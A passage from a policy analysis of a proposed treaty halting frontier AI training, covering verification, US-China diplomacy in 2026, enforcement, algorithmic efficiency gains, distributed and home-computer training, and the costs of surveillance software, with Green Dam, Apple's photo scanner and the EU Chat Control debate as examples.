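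Intelligence could not replace on-site inspections. Satellites and power records are poor at detecting small or carefully hidden sites, and intelligence agencies can be confident and wrong. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American and British officials said that the country had active weapons programmes. Inspectors there had found no evidence that it had revived its nuclear programme, and they turned out to be right.

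Smaller countries would be in a worse position. The draft requires the technical body to share its information with the United States and China, but it does not require either country to share its intelligence with anyone. Kenya or Brazil might have to trust the two countries' assurances that both were complying. The United States and China have an interest in catching each other's violations, which should reassure other members somewhat, but it would not help if the two agreed to ignore them.

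### Where governments stood in late 2026

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but the agreement commits them to little. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the next round of the talks they announced in September would be held by November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. Apart from a channel for incidents, the quoted passages describe only an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and neither proposes limits or inspections. The governments also use different names for the talks. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

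When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Days earlier, the US had moved to further restrict China's access to AI technology, and China had threatened countermeasures. Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump said afterwards that both wanted at least minimal safeguards. When asked what these would be, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to Realitatea.net's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

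At home, the American government has relied on promises from companies. In September the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Outside audits could give companies practice at admitting outsiders, but China would have little reason to trust an auditor chosen by an American company.

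In the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, independent scientists recommend checking computing power, because it is physical, measurable and concentrated in few hands. They suggest that developers notify their government or an international body before a large training run, and that cloud companies confirm the notice before renting out the chips. They consider this technically feasible but are less sure about building checks into the chips, which some experts estimate would take two years and tens of millions of dollars and others think is impossible. They also propose neutral data centres that rival states would build and guard together. The brief does not represent the UN's position, and no government has to act on it.

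Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House and earlier on nuclear arms control, doubts that China would cooperate in good faith. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, he argues that Beijing sees arms control as a trick the United States used to make the Soviet Union lose the Cold War. He would rather the United States keep a large lead. His host, Sebastian Mallaby, had just returned from China, where he found company heads and academics taking the control of AI seriously. Mallaby also thinks American restrictions on chip sales have made cooperation harder, because a country rarely helps police a technology that its rival is trying to deny it.

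China's record on inspections is mixed. It did not join the NPT until 1992, and it has never let another nuclear power inspect its arsenal. But it accepts OPCW inspections of its chemical industry, and in 2002 it became the first of the five recognised nuclear powers to bring an Additional Protocol into force, though a much narrower one than other states accept.

The United States also has reservations about inspections. Its law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and bars inspectors from taking samples out of the country. It would probably insist on the same limits for data centres that do military work. A treaty would also need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, a harder test than any the present talks have faced.

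McGuire does allow for narrow cooperation between rivals. During the Cold War, he says, the Americans and Russians quietly cooperated on locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without a code, because neither wanted a stolen bomb to explode. Exchanging methods for testing AI models seems comparable. Letting Chinese inspectors count chips in Texas would be a much larger step, so Scher and colleagues suggest working up to it in stages, starting with measures to build confidence and make AI work more transparent.

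### Countries that stay outside

Nearly every country belongs to the NPT, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons. Some countries would probably stay out of an AI treaty too. The United States and China have an estimated 82% of the AI computing power sold since 2022. The other 18% is about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, and a country with a twentieth of that could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two hours.

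The MIRI Technical Governance Team describes several ways a country outside the treaty could undermine it without building a superintelligence. Researchers might move there, and companies in member states might send their forbidden work there. The country's own AI companies could undercut competitors that had to pay for compliance. Members would also have to monitor the country, which would be hardest for small states with few intelligence services.

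The team would offer outsiders a bargain similar to the one in the NPT, which promises help with civilian nuclear power to states that forgo nuclear weapons. Countries that joined would get access to the coalition's supervised computing clusters, and poorer ones would also get technical help and have some of the costs paid for them. Members would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out and ban imports of those countries' AI services. They could also impose sanctions and visa bans.

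This should work well on a country that has few chips and needs to trade with the United States or China, as most countries do. A country that already had a few hundred thousand chips could hold out for several years before they wore out, so the team considers it vital that such countries join at the start. The plan also depends on the United States and China wanting the same thing. If either protected a friendly country that stayed out, the other would have little reason to keep punishing its own friends for staying out.

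A member could leave, but it would first have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its covered clusters and anything else that might let it build a superintelligence. The NPT requires only three months' notice. North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT suggests that a government determined to build what a treaty bans would ignore either rule.

### What would follow a violation?

Under the draft, a member that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days. If the explanation doesn't resolve the complaint, the executive council can order more monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, or call for sanctions. A member with credible evidence of a violation could also carry out the last-resort cyber or military attack without asking the council first. It would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop, and the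 other members would promise not to retaliate. The council would review the attack afterwards, though if the attacker sat on the council, it could presumably block any criticism.

Scher and colleagues list precedents for enforcement: sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. By contrast, al-bab's *Syria's non-compliance over chemical weapons causes a dilemma* (2020) notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention has no real means of enforcement, because it assumes that countries willing to sign will also comply.

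None of the countries on Scher and colleagues' list had nuclear weapons when it was bombed. The two countries most capable of building a superintelligence have them, and a treaty promise would give either one only a weak reason to accept an air strike on its own territory. If inspectors caught one of them cheating, the other's most credible threat would be to leave the treaty and resume training AI, which would start the race the treaty is meant to prevent.

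## Could better algorithms or pooled home computers defeat the ban?

Every check described so far depends on dangerous AI needing a large number of chips. Better methods might one day let a few chips do the work of thousands. Home computers might train a model together over the internet, and inspectors counting AI chips would not notice them. Once somebody releases a trained model, copies can run on machines that no inspector will ever see. Some critics conclude that a ban would either fail within a few decades or need a government that watched everybody.

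### How fast do algorithms improve?

Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given AI capability. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 9 × 10²³ FLOP to train today would take 3 × 10²³ next year and 10²³ the year after.

Scher and colleagues use this rate, which comes from a study by Ho and colleagues (2024). For image recognition, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that the computation needed halved about every nine months, or fell by about 2.5 times a year, according to Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). (He is not the Barnett who studied the training improvements in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.)

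Newer estimates are higher. In December 2025, Epoch AI put the rate at about sixfold a year, with a wide range. In a quick analysis of models from 2023 to 2025, published the same month, Scher estimated a rate of 16-fold to 60-fold a year for catching up with what another developer had already achieved. He warned that the analysis might contain major mistakes.

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Ho and colleagues studied models up to 2023 and the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Since then, developers have gained a lot from post-training, for example by teaching models to work through a problem step by step. Estimates based on recent models' test scores include those gains but are less certain, because many developers keep their FLOP totals secret and some may have trained their models to do well on the tests.

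Catching up is easier than leading because the second developer knows that the goal is possible, can read about how others reached it, and can train on the leading model's answers. The second developer's total also excludes the computation used to build the leading model. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and did better on most tests, with about a seventh of the training FLOP. That means the computation needed fell about threefold a year, or faster after accounting for DeepSeek-V3's better performance.

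The price of running AI is also falling, by about 98% a year according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, by the blogger Scott Alexander. Cheaper chips and competition between companies account for some of that drop, so it is a poor measure of progress in algorithms alone.

A treaty body would need to watch both kinds of progress. The slower rates suggest how soon small projects could reach abilities that no AI has yet, while the catch-up rates suggest how soon they could copy abilities that the leading models had when the ban began. A successful ban would stop the leaders from moving further ahead, so small projects would eventually have no more of their abilities left to copy.

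### When could one chip match a banned run?

An H100 running for a year at half its rated 8-bit speed performs about 3 × 10²² FLOP, or one thirty-second of the 10²⁴ that the MIRI draft agreement allows. If algorithms improve by a factor of *r* each year, the time they take to close a gap of *G* times is

years = ln *G* ÷ ln *r*

For a gap of 32, this gives 3.2 years if algorithms improve three times a year, 1.9 years at six times, and about 13 years at 1.3 times. The table also covers slower machines and a larger target of 10²⁷ FLOP, the illustrative figure used in the discussion of breakout time.

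| Machine running for a year | Run it has to match | 6 times a year | 3 times a year | 1.3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 10²⁴ FLOP today | 1.9 years | 3.2 years | 13 years |
| One RTX 5090 gaming card (0.2 H100) | 10²⁴ FLOP today | 2.8 years | 4.6 years | 19 years |
| One Copilot+ laptop (0.02 H100) | 10²⁴ FLOP today | 4.1 years | 6.7 years | 28 years |
| One H100 | 10²⁷ FLOP today | 5.8 years | 9.4 years | 40 years |
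| One Copilot+ laptop | 10²⁷ FLOP today | 8 years | 13 years | 54 years |

The owner of that H100 would still be within the legal limit on FLOP. The chip would perform the same 3 × 10²² operations, but they would produce a model as good as one that takes 10²⁴ today. A fixed limit therefore permits better models every year. Scher and colleagues expect that when the treaty begins, a model trained at their limit will be more capable, perhaps much more capable, than one trained at that limit in 2025.

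People can already download models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, so the first three rows are less alarming than they look. The last two matter more if models become dangerous somewhere near 10²⁷ FLOP, but nobody knows the threshold.

The time estimates for laptops are probably too short. Researchers measure progress mostly on large models, and some improvements help large models more than small ones. For example, the transformer's advantage over earlier designs grows with model size. A laptop also has too little memory to train a large model, however long it runs.

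Falling hardware prices would shorten the 13 years. Alexander says that the price of a given amount of computing speed falls by 30% a year. The same money would then buy about 1.4 times as much computation a year later. If algorithms also improved by 1.3 times a year, effective computation would grow nearly 1.9 times a year, and the 13 years would shrink to less than six. Matthew Barnett makes a related point about taxes and production bans. He cites a historical trend of computing prices halving every two to three years, so even a 1,000% increase in the cost of hardware might cause a delay of only a decade.

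A single discovery could also save a small project several years. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer was worth about two years of ordinary progress. Another advance of that size would cut the gap for one H100 from 32 times to less than five. With progress of 1.3 times a year, closing the gap would then take less than six years instead of 13.

### How much would a research ban slow progress?

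The difference between three years and thirteen comes entirely from assuming that a ban slows research. A rate of 1.3 times a year is about a quarter of the older estimate's pace and a seventh of Epoch AI's.

Scher guessed that a credible ban would cut work on the most advanced AI to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If progress fell in proportion, a yearly gain of 3 times would shrink to at most 1.12 times, and a yearly gain of 6 times to at most 1.2 times. By that calculation, a yearly gain of 1.3 times is slightly pessimistic.

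Progress might not fall in proportion to the number of researchers, though. Thousands of people working on the same problems often duplicate each other's efforts, so if only a tenth of them remained, they would probably produce more than a tenth of the results. AI systems can also do a growing share of the work. Peter Barnett's study of 36 training improvements showed that many useful ideas need little computation to develop.

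The ban might also slow the search for better algorithms. Companies now spend heavily on AI research because they expect to sell the results, and few investors would fund a training method that nobody could legally use. Students would choose other subjects, conferences would shrink, and a secret team would have fewer published ideas to borrow. The team would also struggle to find out which methods from its small experiments worked at a larger scale.

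Nobody has tried such a ban, so the rate of 1.3 is only an illustration. The treaty's technical body could measure actual progress by training small models each year with the best methods known and recording how much computation they needed. It could use the results to decide when to lower the limits, but they would not reveal methods that a secret team had kept to itself.

### Training a model at scattered sites

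Training a large model over the internet is hard with ordinary methods, because the machines exchange results after every small step. For the eight-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, one exchange takes more than two minutes over a 1 Gbit/s connection. If each step took ten seconds to compute, the machines would spend over 90% of their time waiting.

Distributed training reduces the waiting by exchanging results less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for 500 steps. The sites then combine their changes and continue from the combined version. In the example above, the machines would calculate for 5,000 seconds and then spend about two minutes on the exchange, so they would wait less than 3% of the time. Developers can also shorten each exchange by sending rounded numbers or only the largest changes.

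Training a model across distant sites works over ordinary internet connections. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect used about 6 × 10²² FLOP to train INTELLECT-1, a ten-billion-parameter model, on up to 112 H100s across three continents. In early 2026 the Covenant-72B paper reported training a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion word fragments, which takes nearly 5 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb.

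Alexander finds such results reassuring, because the largest successful run of this kind had reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model. That run also used proper AI chips, though in different places. But Covenant-72B used about half the computation that the MIRI draft treaty would allow for any training run, so scattered training has nearly reached the scale that inspectors are supposed to prevent.

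A company trying to evade the treaty would probably use small server rooms rather than home computers. Suppose it put eight H100s in each of fourteen offices. Each office would be under the limit of sixteen, but all 112 chips would legally be one covered cluster because they were working on the same job. If they lost no time on communication, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three and a half months. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP the same way would take a thousand times as many chips or a thousand times as long.

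Satellites and electricity records would not help inspectors find fourteen small offices. Sales records might still show that one company had bought 112 H100s, and the staff who installed them might talk. Inspectors would therefore depend on the same tools as for any other small cluster, which is why the draft's restriction on research into distributed training makes sense. The restriction came too late for DiLoCo, which is already public.

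Memory requirements and diminishing returns still limit training at scattered sites. Each site normally needs enough memory for a full working copy of the model, which takes about 16 bytes per parameter in ordinary training. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would need more than ten terabytes, or well over a hundred H100s, at every site. Developers can split one copy between sites, but then the sites have to go back to exchanging data at every training step. Adding more sites also helps less and less, because their separate changes to the model overlap or conflict when developers combine them.

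### How many home computers would it take?

Volunteers have pooled home computers on a very large scale before, through Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move. In April 2020, during the Covid pandemic, it reported more than 2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, enough to perform 10²⁴ operations in less than six days. But Folding@home could give each computer a separate piece of work and wait hours or days for the answer, while machines training a model together have to keep combining their results.

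Plan A, the AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, includes an estimate of how many ordinary devices it would take to train one leading model. According to Alexander, it would take about 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, linked together. He thinks the Chinese government might barely manage to enlist that many machines, but could not do it secretly.

A rough calculation can assume that the world has eight billion phones and computers and that the average one is as fast as a Copilot+ laptop. The estimate of 5–10% would then mean 400–800 million devices. Six hundred million of them would have the same combined rated speed as 12 million H100s. If they worked as efficiently as a data centre, they would perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about a day. At about 1% of that efficiency, they would take a hundred days.

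Losses that large are believable for phones and laptops that have slow connections and little memory, and that their owners switch off or carry out of the house. Many devices are also slower than a new laptop, so the true loss might be smaller. The estimate depends heavily on this loss. If better methods reduced it to 90%, the share would fall to 0.5–1%, still 40–80 million machines. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, an equally capable model would need only 0.2–0.4% of the world's machines after three years.

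The estimate is also for a leading model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, whereas the MIRI draft bans runs a thousand times smaller. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need proportionally fewer machines, between 400,000 and 800,000. Criminals have taken over that many before. The Conficker worm infected millions of computers in 2008 and 2009. The owners of hijacked machines often notice nothing, because sending spam uses little processing power. But training would run the processors at full power for months, and many owners would notice the noise, the heat or a flat battery.

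Gaming cards would be a better choice than phones. Some are suitable for demanding AI work and largely exempt from American export controls, so IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* calls them potential substitutes for data-centre chips. On paper, 160 RTX 5090s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. If they lost 90% of their capacity to communication and interruptions, the same work would take 1,600 cards. One or two thousand committed enthusiasts are far more likely to conspire to do this than the owners of a tenth of the world's phones.

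Their cards would still be short of memory. An RTX 5090 has 32 GB, enough to train a model with about two billion parameters by ordinary methods. To use 10²⁴ FLOP on such a small model, the group would have to train it on about 83 trillion word fragments, and further training would barely improve the model long before they reached that total. A larger model would need several cards in each home, or much more traffic between homes.

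A group like this would find it difficult to stay secret because it would have to recruit strangers, distribute its software and tell people where to connect. An investigator could join as easily as anyone else. A group of close friends small enough to keep the project secret would not own 1,600 gaming cards. The main danger would come from a country that let such a project operate openly. Other governments would then have to pressure that country, as they would over a declared data centre.

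The number of home machines is also growing. Alexander says that at current rates the world's consumer computing power will reach twice its 2026 level in the mid-2030s. Plan A treats much faster growth as a risk and proposes limiting the sale of consumer chips or redesigning them in response. But it would also require AI companies to publish the research behind their models, to keep power from concentrating in a few hands. This would give anyone pooling home machines the best available methods, which fits badly with the plan's reliance on those machines being too weak.

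### Models that people have already downloaded

Home users can already run models trained with more computation than the treaty allows, because running a model takes far less computation than training it. Scher and colleagues put the training of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the treaty's limit. Anyone can download the model, and it fits on one H100 or in the shared memory of an expensive laptop. It uses about five billion of its parameters for each word fragment, which takes roughly 10¹⁰ FLOP. At 30 fragments a second, a home user would need about half a million years to perform as much computation as OpenAI used to train it.

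DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, needs more memory. A compressed version runs on the largest Mac Studio.

Neither MIRI nor the AI Futures Project proposes to search for these copies. Plan A would stop American and Chinese companies from training new models for public release after 2030. Alexander calls this a real loss of freedom but points out that nobody would have to check home computers, because the supply of new models would stop.

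It might stop too late. In 2026 the American government temporarily banned Anthropic's model Claude Fable over fears that hackers and terrorists would use it, and Anthropic kept a more worrying model, Mythos, from the public. Alexander expected freely downloadable models to become as capable as these within 6–12 months if trends held. A company can add safeguards to a model on its own servers or withdraw it, but users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded.

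Users can also improve an existing model, which takes much less computation than training one from scratch. Sixteen uninspected H100s are enough to break the draft's limit on such post-training within months. Scher and colleagues worry about future discoveries that make better use of post-training, or of the computation a model uses while answering. Recent models already do better on hard problems when they use more computation to answer. A new method could make a harmless model on someone's laptop more dangerous without a large training run.

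This seems a more serious gap in the ban than pooled phones, because it needs no conspiracy or unusual hardware and the models are already widely available. How serious it is depends on how capable the best released model is when the ban begins, which is a strong argument for acting early. Scher and colleagues say that governments need to stop AI development before anyone has trained a dangerous model, because controls on running models would be more invasive than controls on training them.

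### Would a lasting ban need a police state?

Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. They point out that if the computation needed for a given capability falls by three times a year, the limit on unmonitored chips has to fall just as fast to give the same protection. Their limit is now 16 H100-equivalents, and this is where it would have to go:

| Yearly algorithmic progress | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years | After 30 years |
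|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 2.7 | 0.07 | Under 0.001 | Under 0.001 |
| 3 times | 5.3 | 0.6 | Under 0.001 | Under 0.001 |
| 1.3 times | 12 | 7 | 1.2 | 0.006 |
| 1.1 times | 15 | 12 | 6 | 0.9 |

If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the limit would fall to the level of a single Copilot+ laptop in about six years. At 1.3 times a year, this would take about 25 years, so even a research ban that greatly slowed progress might not protect laptops from regulation for as long as Scher and colleagues want the halt to last. At 1.1 times, a thirty-year ban would affect people who own AI chips or several gaming cards, but not ordinary laptop users.

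Matthew Barnett based his case against a long pause on this trend. He notes that a human brain runs on about 12 watts, so nothing in physics seems to prevent human-level intelligence on a small machine. He concludes from one estimate of the brain's computing speed that training a human-level AI should eventually take only about 10²⁴ FLOP. The usual form of this calculation multiplies 10¹⁵ operations a second by about 30 years of life. In 2023, 10²⁴ FLOP cost around $1 million, and it is also the most that the MIRI draft would allow.

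The brain shows only that an efficient method is possible. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce one, and people may need a very long time to find another. But a ban meant to last indefinitely has to account for the possibility that they will find one.

Barnett then argues that once training was cheap, a country that broke the ban might become extremely rich. He compares it to a tax haven, which profits because other countries keep their taxes high. Governments have repeatedly tried and failed to get rid of tax havens. Small teams also make much of the progress in algorithms, so stopping it would mean policing what people write and publish. He concludes that a "global police state" is plausibly the only way to maintain a pause for more than a few decades, though he says this depends on hard questions about how well countries can cooperate.

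He illustrates such a state by quoting the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined a compulsory "freedom tag" worn around the neck, with cameras and microphones. Computers would analyse the recordings live and pass anything suspicious to an officer at a monitoring station. Barnett does not accuse supporters of a pause of wanting this. He would accept a police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he found the evidence for such a catastrophe too abstract.

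Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made a similar argument in the same debate, which Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023) summarises. She expected a pause to get harder to enforce each year as training hardware became cheaper and smaller, and she expected illegal laboratories to rent computers in countries that had not joined. She thought that most treaties like this fail and that a successful one would involve some degree of global tyranny.

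Alexander agreed that a ban could not last forever. Once people could train advanced AI on laptops, governments would have to restrict computers to ever older designs (he suggested the MS-DOS machines of 1990, then punch cards) or accept that AI was coming. But he called it "silly" to worry about world dictatorship, because a treaty that interfered with people's laptops and gaming machines would lose public support and collapse. He thought drastic limits on computing might delay advanced AI by about thirty years.

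Alexander's prediction is bad news for supporters of a permanent ban, but it undermines the claim that a ban leads to tyranny, because governments that found the rules too expensive or unpopular could stop enforcing them. However, a government that believed AI running on one laptop could kill everyone might go much further than he expects, and some governments do not need public support to monitor their citizens.

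### Technologies that ordinary rules have held back

Barnett's own essay describes several technologies that governments have held back for decades without a police state. American law allows companies to build nuclear power stations, but regulation has become so strict that nuclear capacity has hardly grown since 1990. Germany announced a three-month nuclear moratorium in 2011 and ended up phasing out nuclear power. Many countries have banned human cloning. Barnett uses these cases to show that a temporary pause on AI could become permanent, but they also show that fairly ordinary institutions can sustain a long halt.

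David Manheim, another participant in the 2023 debate, added the ban on chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. He thought that most treaties do some good even when they fall short of their aims, and that none had led to global tyranny. Alexander later gave the example of California, which has made it so hard to build houses that people a century ago might have thought only an extremely competent police state could do it.

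None of these is a close match for AI. A nuclear reactor is too large to hide, and cloning a person brings little profit. People can copy a training method and send it abroad in seconds, as they did with encryption software in the 1990s. An AI developer would also expect far greater rewards than someone who built an illegal house.

But copying something is much easier than inventing it. Encryption programs spread so easily because they already existed and worked. A ban on AI research is meant to prevent the invention itself, which usually takes money, experienced colleagues and many failed experiments. Regulation can deprive researchers of all three without anyone monitoring the public. A research ban therefore has a fair chance of working for a while against methods that don't yet exist, but it offers no protection once somebody publishes one that works on a laptop.

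The examples also cover at most about fifty years. They provide little evidence about a ban that lasts for centuries, but few proposals need it to last that long. Plan A aims for a ten-year delay. In its scenario, superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, according to the AI Futures Project. Barnett's argument is about what happens after a few decades, so it barely applies to a plan like that and is much stronger against an indefinite ban.

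Scher and colleagues accept much of the technical argument, which is one reason they want to restrict research. They are unsure whether anyone could monitor home computers, and they consider it "certainly not morally desirable" to try.

That leaves them without a good option if the restrictions fail. They acknowledge that world leaders might one day have to choose between the risk of a secret project succeeding and the risk of ending the treaty to build superintelligence themselves. They would consider lifting the halt after researchers had spent years showing that they could solve the problem of making AI safe. Ordinary computers would become part of the problem only if laptops became capable of training advanced AI before that work was finished.

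## What would surveillance software on personal computers add, and what would it cost?

If ordinary laptops ever became able to train dangerous AI, governments would face pressure to put surveillance software on them. Neither MIRI nor the AI Futures Project proposes this. It is still worth working out what the software would have to do, because people who say a ban needs spyware usually assume that spyware would work.

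### Identifying, reporting and staying installed

The program would first have to recognise banned AI work. Training keeps a computer's graphics processor busy with matrix multiplication for a long time, which a program with enough access could observe. But video games, film editing and scientific simulations also keep the processor busy, and many games now use a small AI model to sharpen the picture. Most AI training at home would also be legal, since the MIRI draft agreement lets anyone use up to 10²² FLOP without permission. An RTX 5090 gaming card needs at least nine months to do that much, so the program would have to keep a running total for each machine. The authorities would also need to know which machines were working together, because fifty computers could jointly exceed the limit while each did a legal amount.

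Recognising banned research would be much harder. A better training method might begin as a page of algebra or ten lines of code, so the software would have to scan people's documents and messages for ideas that even experts might not recognise as important. A researcher could also avoid the software by working on paper.

If each government collected the software's reports from its own country, a cheating government could delete the ones about its secret project. If an international body collected them, software partly under Beijing's control would run on American computers, and software partly under Washington's control would run on Chinese ones. Neither country seems likely to accept that. In 2024 the United States banned sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky because the Russian government might exploit the deep access such software has.

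The owner of a computer can normally delete any program on it or install a different operating system. Makers of online games have struggled with this for years, and some try to stop cheating by requiring players to install a program that starts with the computer and has more privileges than ordinary software. Some cheats now avoid running anything on the player's computer by using a second computer, connected through an expansion card, to read the game's memory. A government could outlaw computers that start without the approved software, but that would mean banning operating systems that users can freely modify, such as Linux, which runs most of the world's web servers.

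The software would also have to be on nearly every computer. If it ran on 99% of two billion machines, 20 million would still lack it, and a violator might need only a few dozen. Old computers would keep working without an internet connection. The authorities could treat any computer that sent no reports as suspicious, but then they would also suspect everyone who had stopped using an old laptop.

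### Whom would it catch?

Surveillance software would add most where chip controls are weakest. It might detect activities that counting AI chips does not reveal, such as a group pooling gaming cards over the internet, a hobbyist giving a downloaded model an illegal amount of extra training, or a former researcher testing ideas at home. If somebody had already released a dangerous model that ran on a laptop, the software might also be one of the few ways to find the copies. However, a small change to a copy's parameters would stop it from matching the file on the authorities' list.

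Surveillance software would mostly catch careless people, because anyone prepared to risk prison could buy a second-hand computer and keep it offline. A large project that pooled many people's computers would be easier to catch, since some members would probably leave the software running, but an investigator could also expose such a project by joining it.

Surveillance software would affect a determined state the least. The state could give its researchers computers that never had the software, and its secret project would probably use data-centre chips anyway. Monitoring everyone else's laptops would also not stop a state from secretly using better algorithms. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, one commenter pointed out that if somebody found an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence, the American and Chinese governments could each use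 it without the other knowing.

### How many innocent people would it flag?

Even a very accurate program would mostly flag innocent people, because almost nobody would be breaking the ban. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the software runs on two billion computers and raises one false alarm a year for every 10,000 of them. It would flag 200,000 innocent users annually. If ten people in the world were really training banned models at home, and the software caught all ten, the chance that any given alarm was real would be

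10 ÷ (10 + 200,000)

or about one in 20,000. The result depends heavily on the error rate:

| False alarms in a year | Innocent users flagged | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100 computers | 20 million | 1 in 2 million |
| 1 per 10,000 computers | 200,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 per million computers | 2,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 1 per 100 million computers | 20 | 1 in 3 |

Investigating 200,000 alarms at one day each would keep about 900 investigators busy all year. The world's governments could afford that, but the investigations would be much harder on the people who had to hand over their computers and explain what was on them.

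One false alarm per 10,000 computers is also an optimistic assumption. Kimpson's power-cable detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. If the computers were always on, the rate assumed here would be one in about 88 million hours, which is ten million times lower. Kimpson's figure rests on a single alarm, however. Investigators could also wait until a computer had raised several alarms, which would remove most random errors but not systematic ones. For example, a film student whose computer rendered animations every night might set off the alarm repeatedly.

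### Green Dam and Apple's photo scanner

China came closest to putting monitoring software on every new computer. In May 2009 its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told manufacturers to include a program called Green Dam on all personal computers sold there from 1 July. The program was supposed to protect children from pornography, and it checked web addresses, pictures and the words people typed. Researchers at the University of Michigan found that it also filtered political terms, including references to Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement. Its picture filter relied largely on skin colour, and users reported that it blocked pictures of the orange cartoon cat Garfield but allowed pictures of naked people with dark skin.

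The Michigan researchers found after about twelve hours of testing that any website a user visited could exploit Green Dam to take control of the computer. Chinese internet users, foreign governments and computer makers objected to the program. The ministry postponed the requirement the day before it was due to start. In August the minister said home users would not have to install Green Dam, though schools and internet cafes would still use it.

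The Chinese government has other ways to watch people online. Its counter-terrorism law requires telecom and internet companies to provide technical access and help with decryption, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). So although Green Dam met strong resistance even under a government with few legal limits, its failure doesn't show that China could never impose such software.

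In August 2021 Apple announced a narrower and much more carefully designed plan, in which iPhones would check photos before uploading them to its iCloud storage service. The phone would compare each photo's digital fingerprint with a list of known images of child sexual abuse, and Apple's staff would look at an account only after about thirty matches. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at one in a trillion a year. Within weeks, outsiders had extracted the fingerprinting program and created pairs of different pictures with the same fingerprint. According to Tsai's *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (2025), Apple delayed the plan and then abandoned it in December 2022. A company executive later said that scanning everyone's files would create new openings for data thieves and could lead to broader surveillance.

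At Apple's claimed error rate, two billion users would produce one false alarm every 500 years. Apple could aim for such a low rate because it was looking for copies of known pictures and required many matches. There is no comparable list of known examples for banned AI training, so the software would have to classify activity it had never recorded before, and one long training run might be the only evidence.

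*Bugs in Our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a paper by fourteen security researchers, makes the general case against such scanning, which it calls client-side scanning because it happens on the user's own device. A criminal can study the scanner on his own phone and learn how to evade it, or send an innocent person a file designed to set it off. A government could add political material to the list of things the scanner looks for without changing the program, and if the list is secret, users cannot tell what is on it. The researchers concluded that this amounts to bulk interception spread across everybody's devices. The Chinese government had presented Green Dam as a way to protect children, but the software also contained political terms, which suggests that the researchers were right to worry about the list.

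### The European dispute over private messages

The European Union has argued about scanning private messages since May 2022. Under the European Commission's original proposal, an authority could order a messaging service to search for child abuse images for up to 24 months, or for adults grooming children for up to 12 months, according to Mondaq's *Chat Control*. The orders would have covered end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and the recipient can read, so services would probably have had to scan them on people's own devices. The European Parliament voted in 2023 to exclude encrypted messages. The member states gave up on compulsory scanning in late 2025, though critics quoted by Tsai said the states' new text would still pressure companies to scan "voluntarily".

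An interim law from July 2026 lets companies scan unencrypted messages until April 2028. According to Bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"*, the law does not allow them to check messages on a device before encryption, and a person has to confirm each suspected case before the company reports it.

The permanent rules were still unsettled in early December. Negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave out encrypted messages, but on 1 December a leaked proposal from Ireland, which was chairing the member states' side, removed the explicit protection for them. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow scanning on people's devices after all, as the news site netzpolitik.org reported in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*. The negotiators planned to finish on 8 December, but the site considered that far from certain.

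More than 600 scientists from 34 countries wrote to the negotiators that week. They said nobody can yet build a detector for new abuse images or grooming with an error rate below a few per cent, and compared scanning before encryption to putting a camera in every living room, according to TechRadar's *Chat Control*. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove abuse images from the internet, disagrees. It says technology for matching known images works and protects privacy, and that searching only individual suspects would be a mistake given the scale of the abuse.

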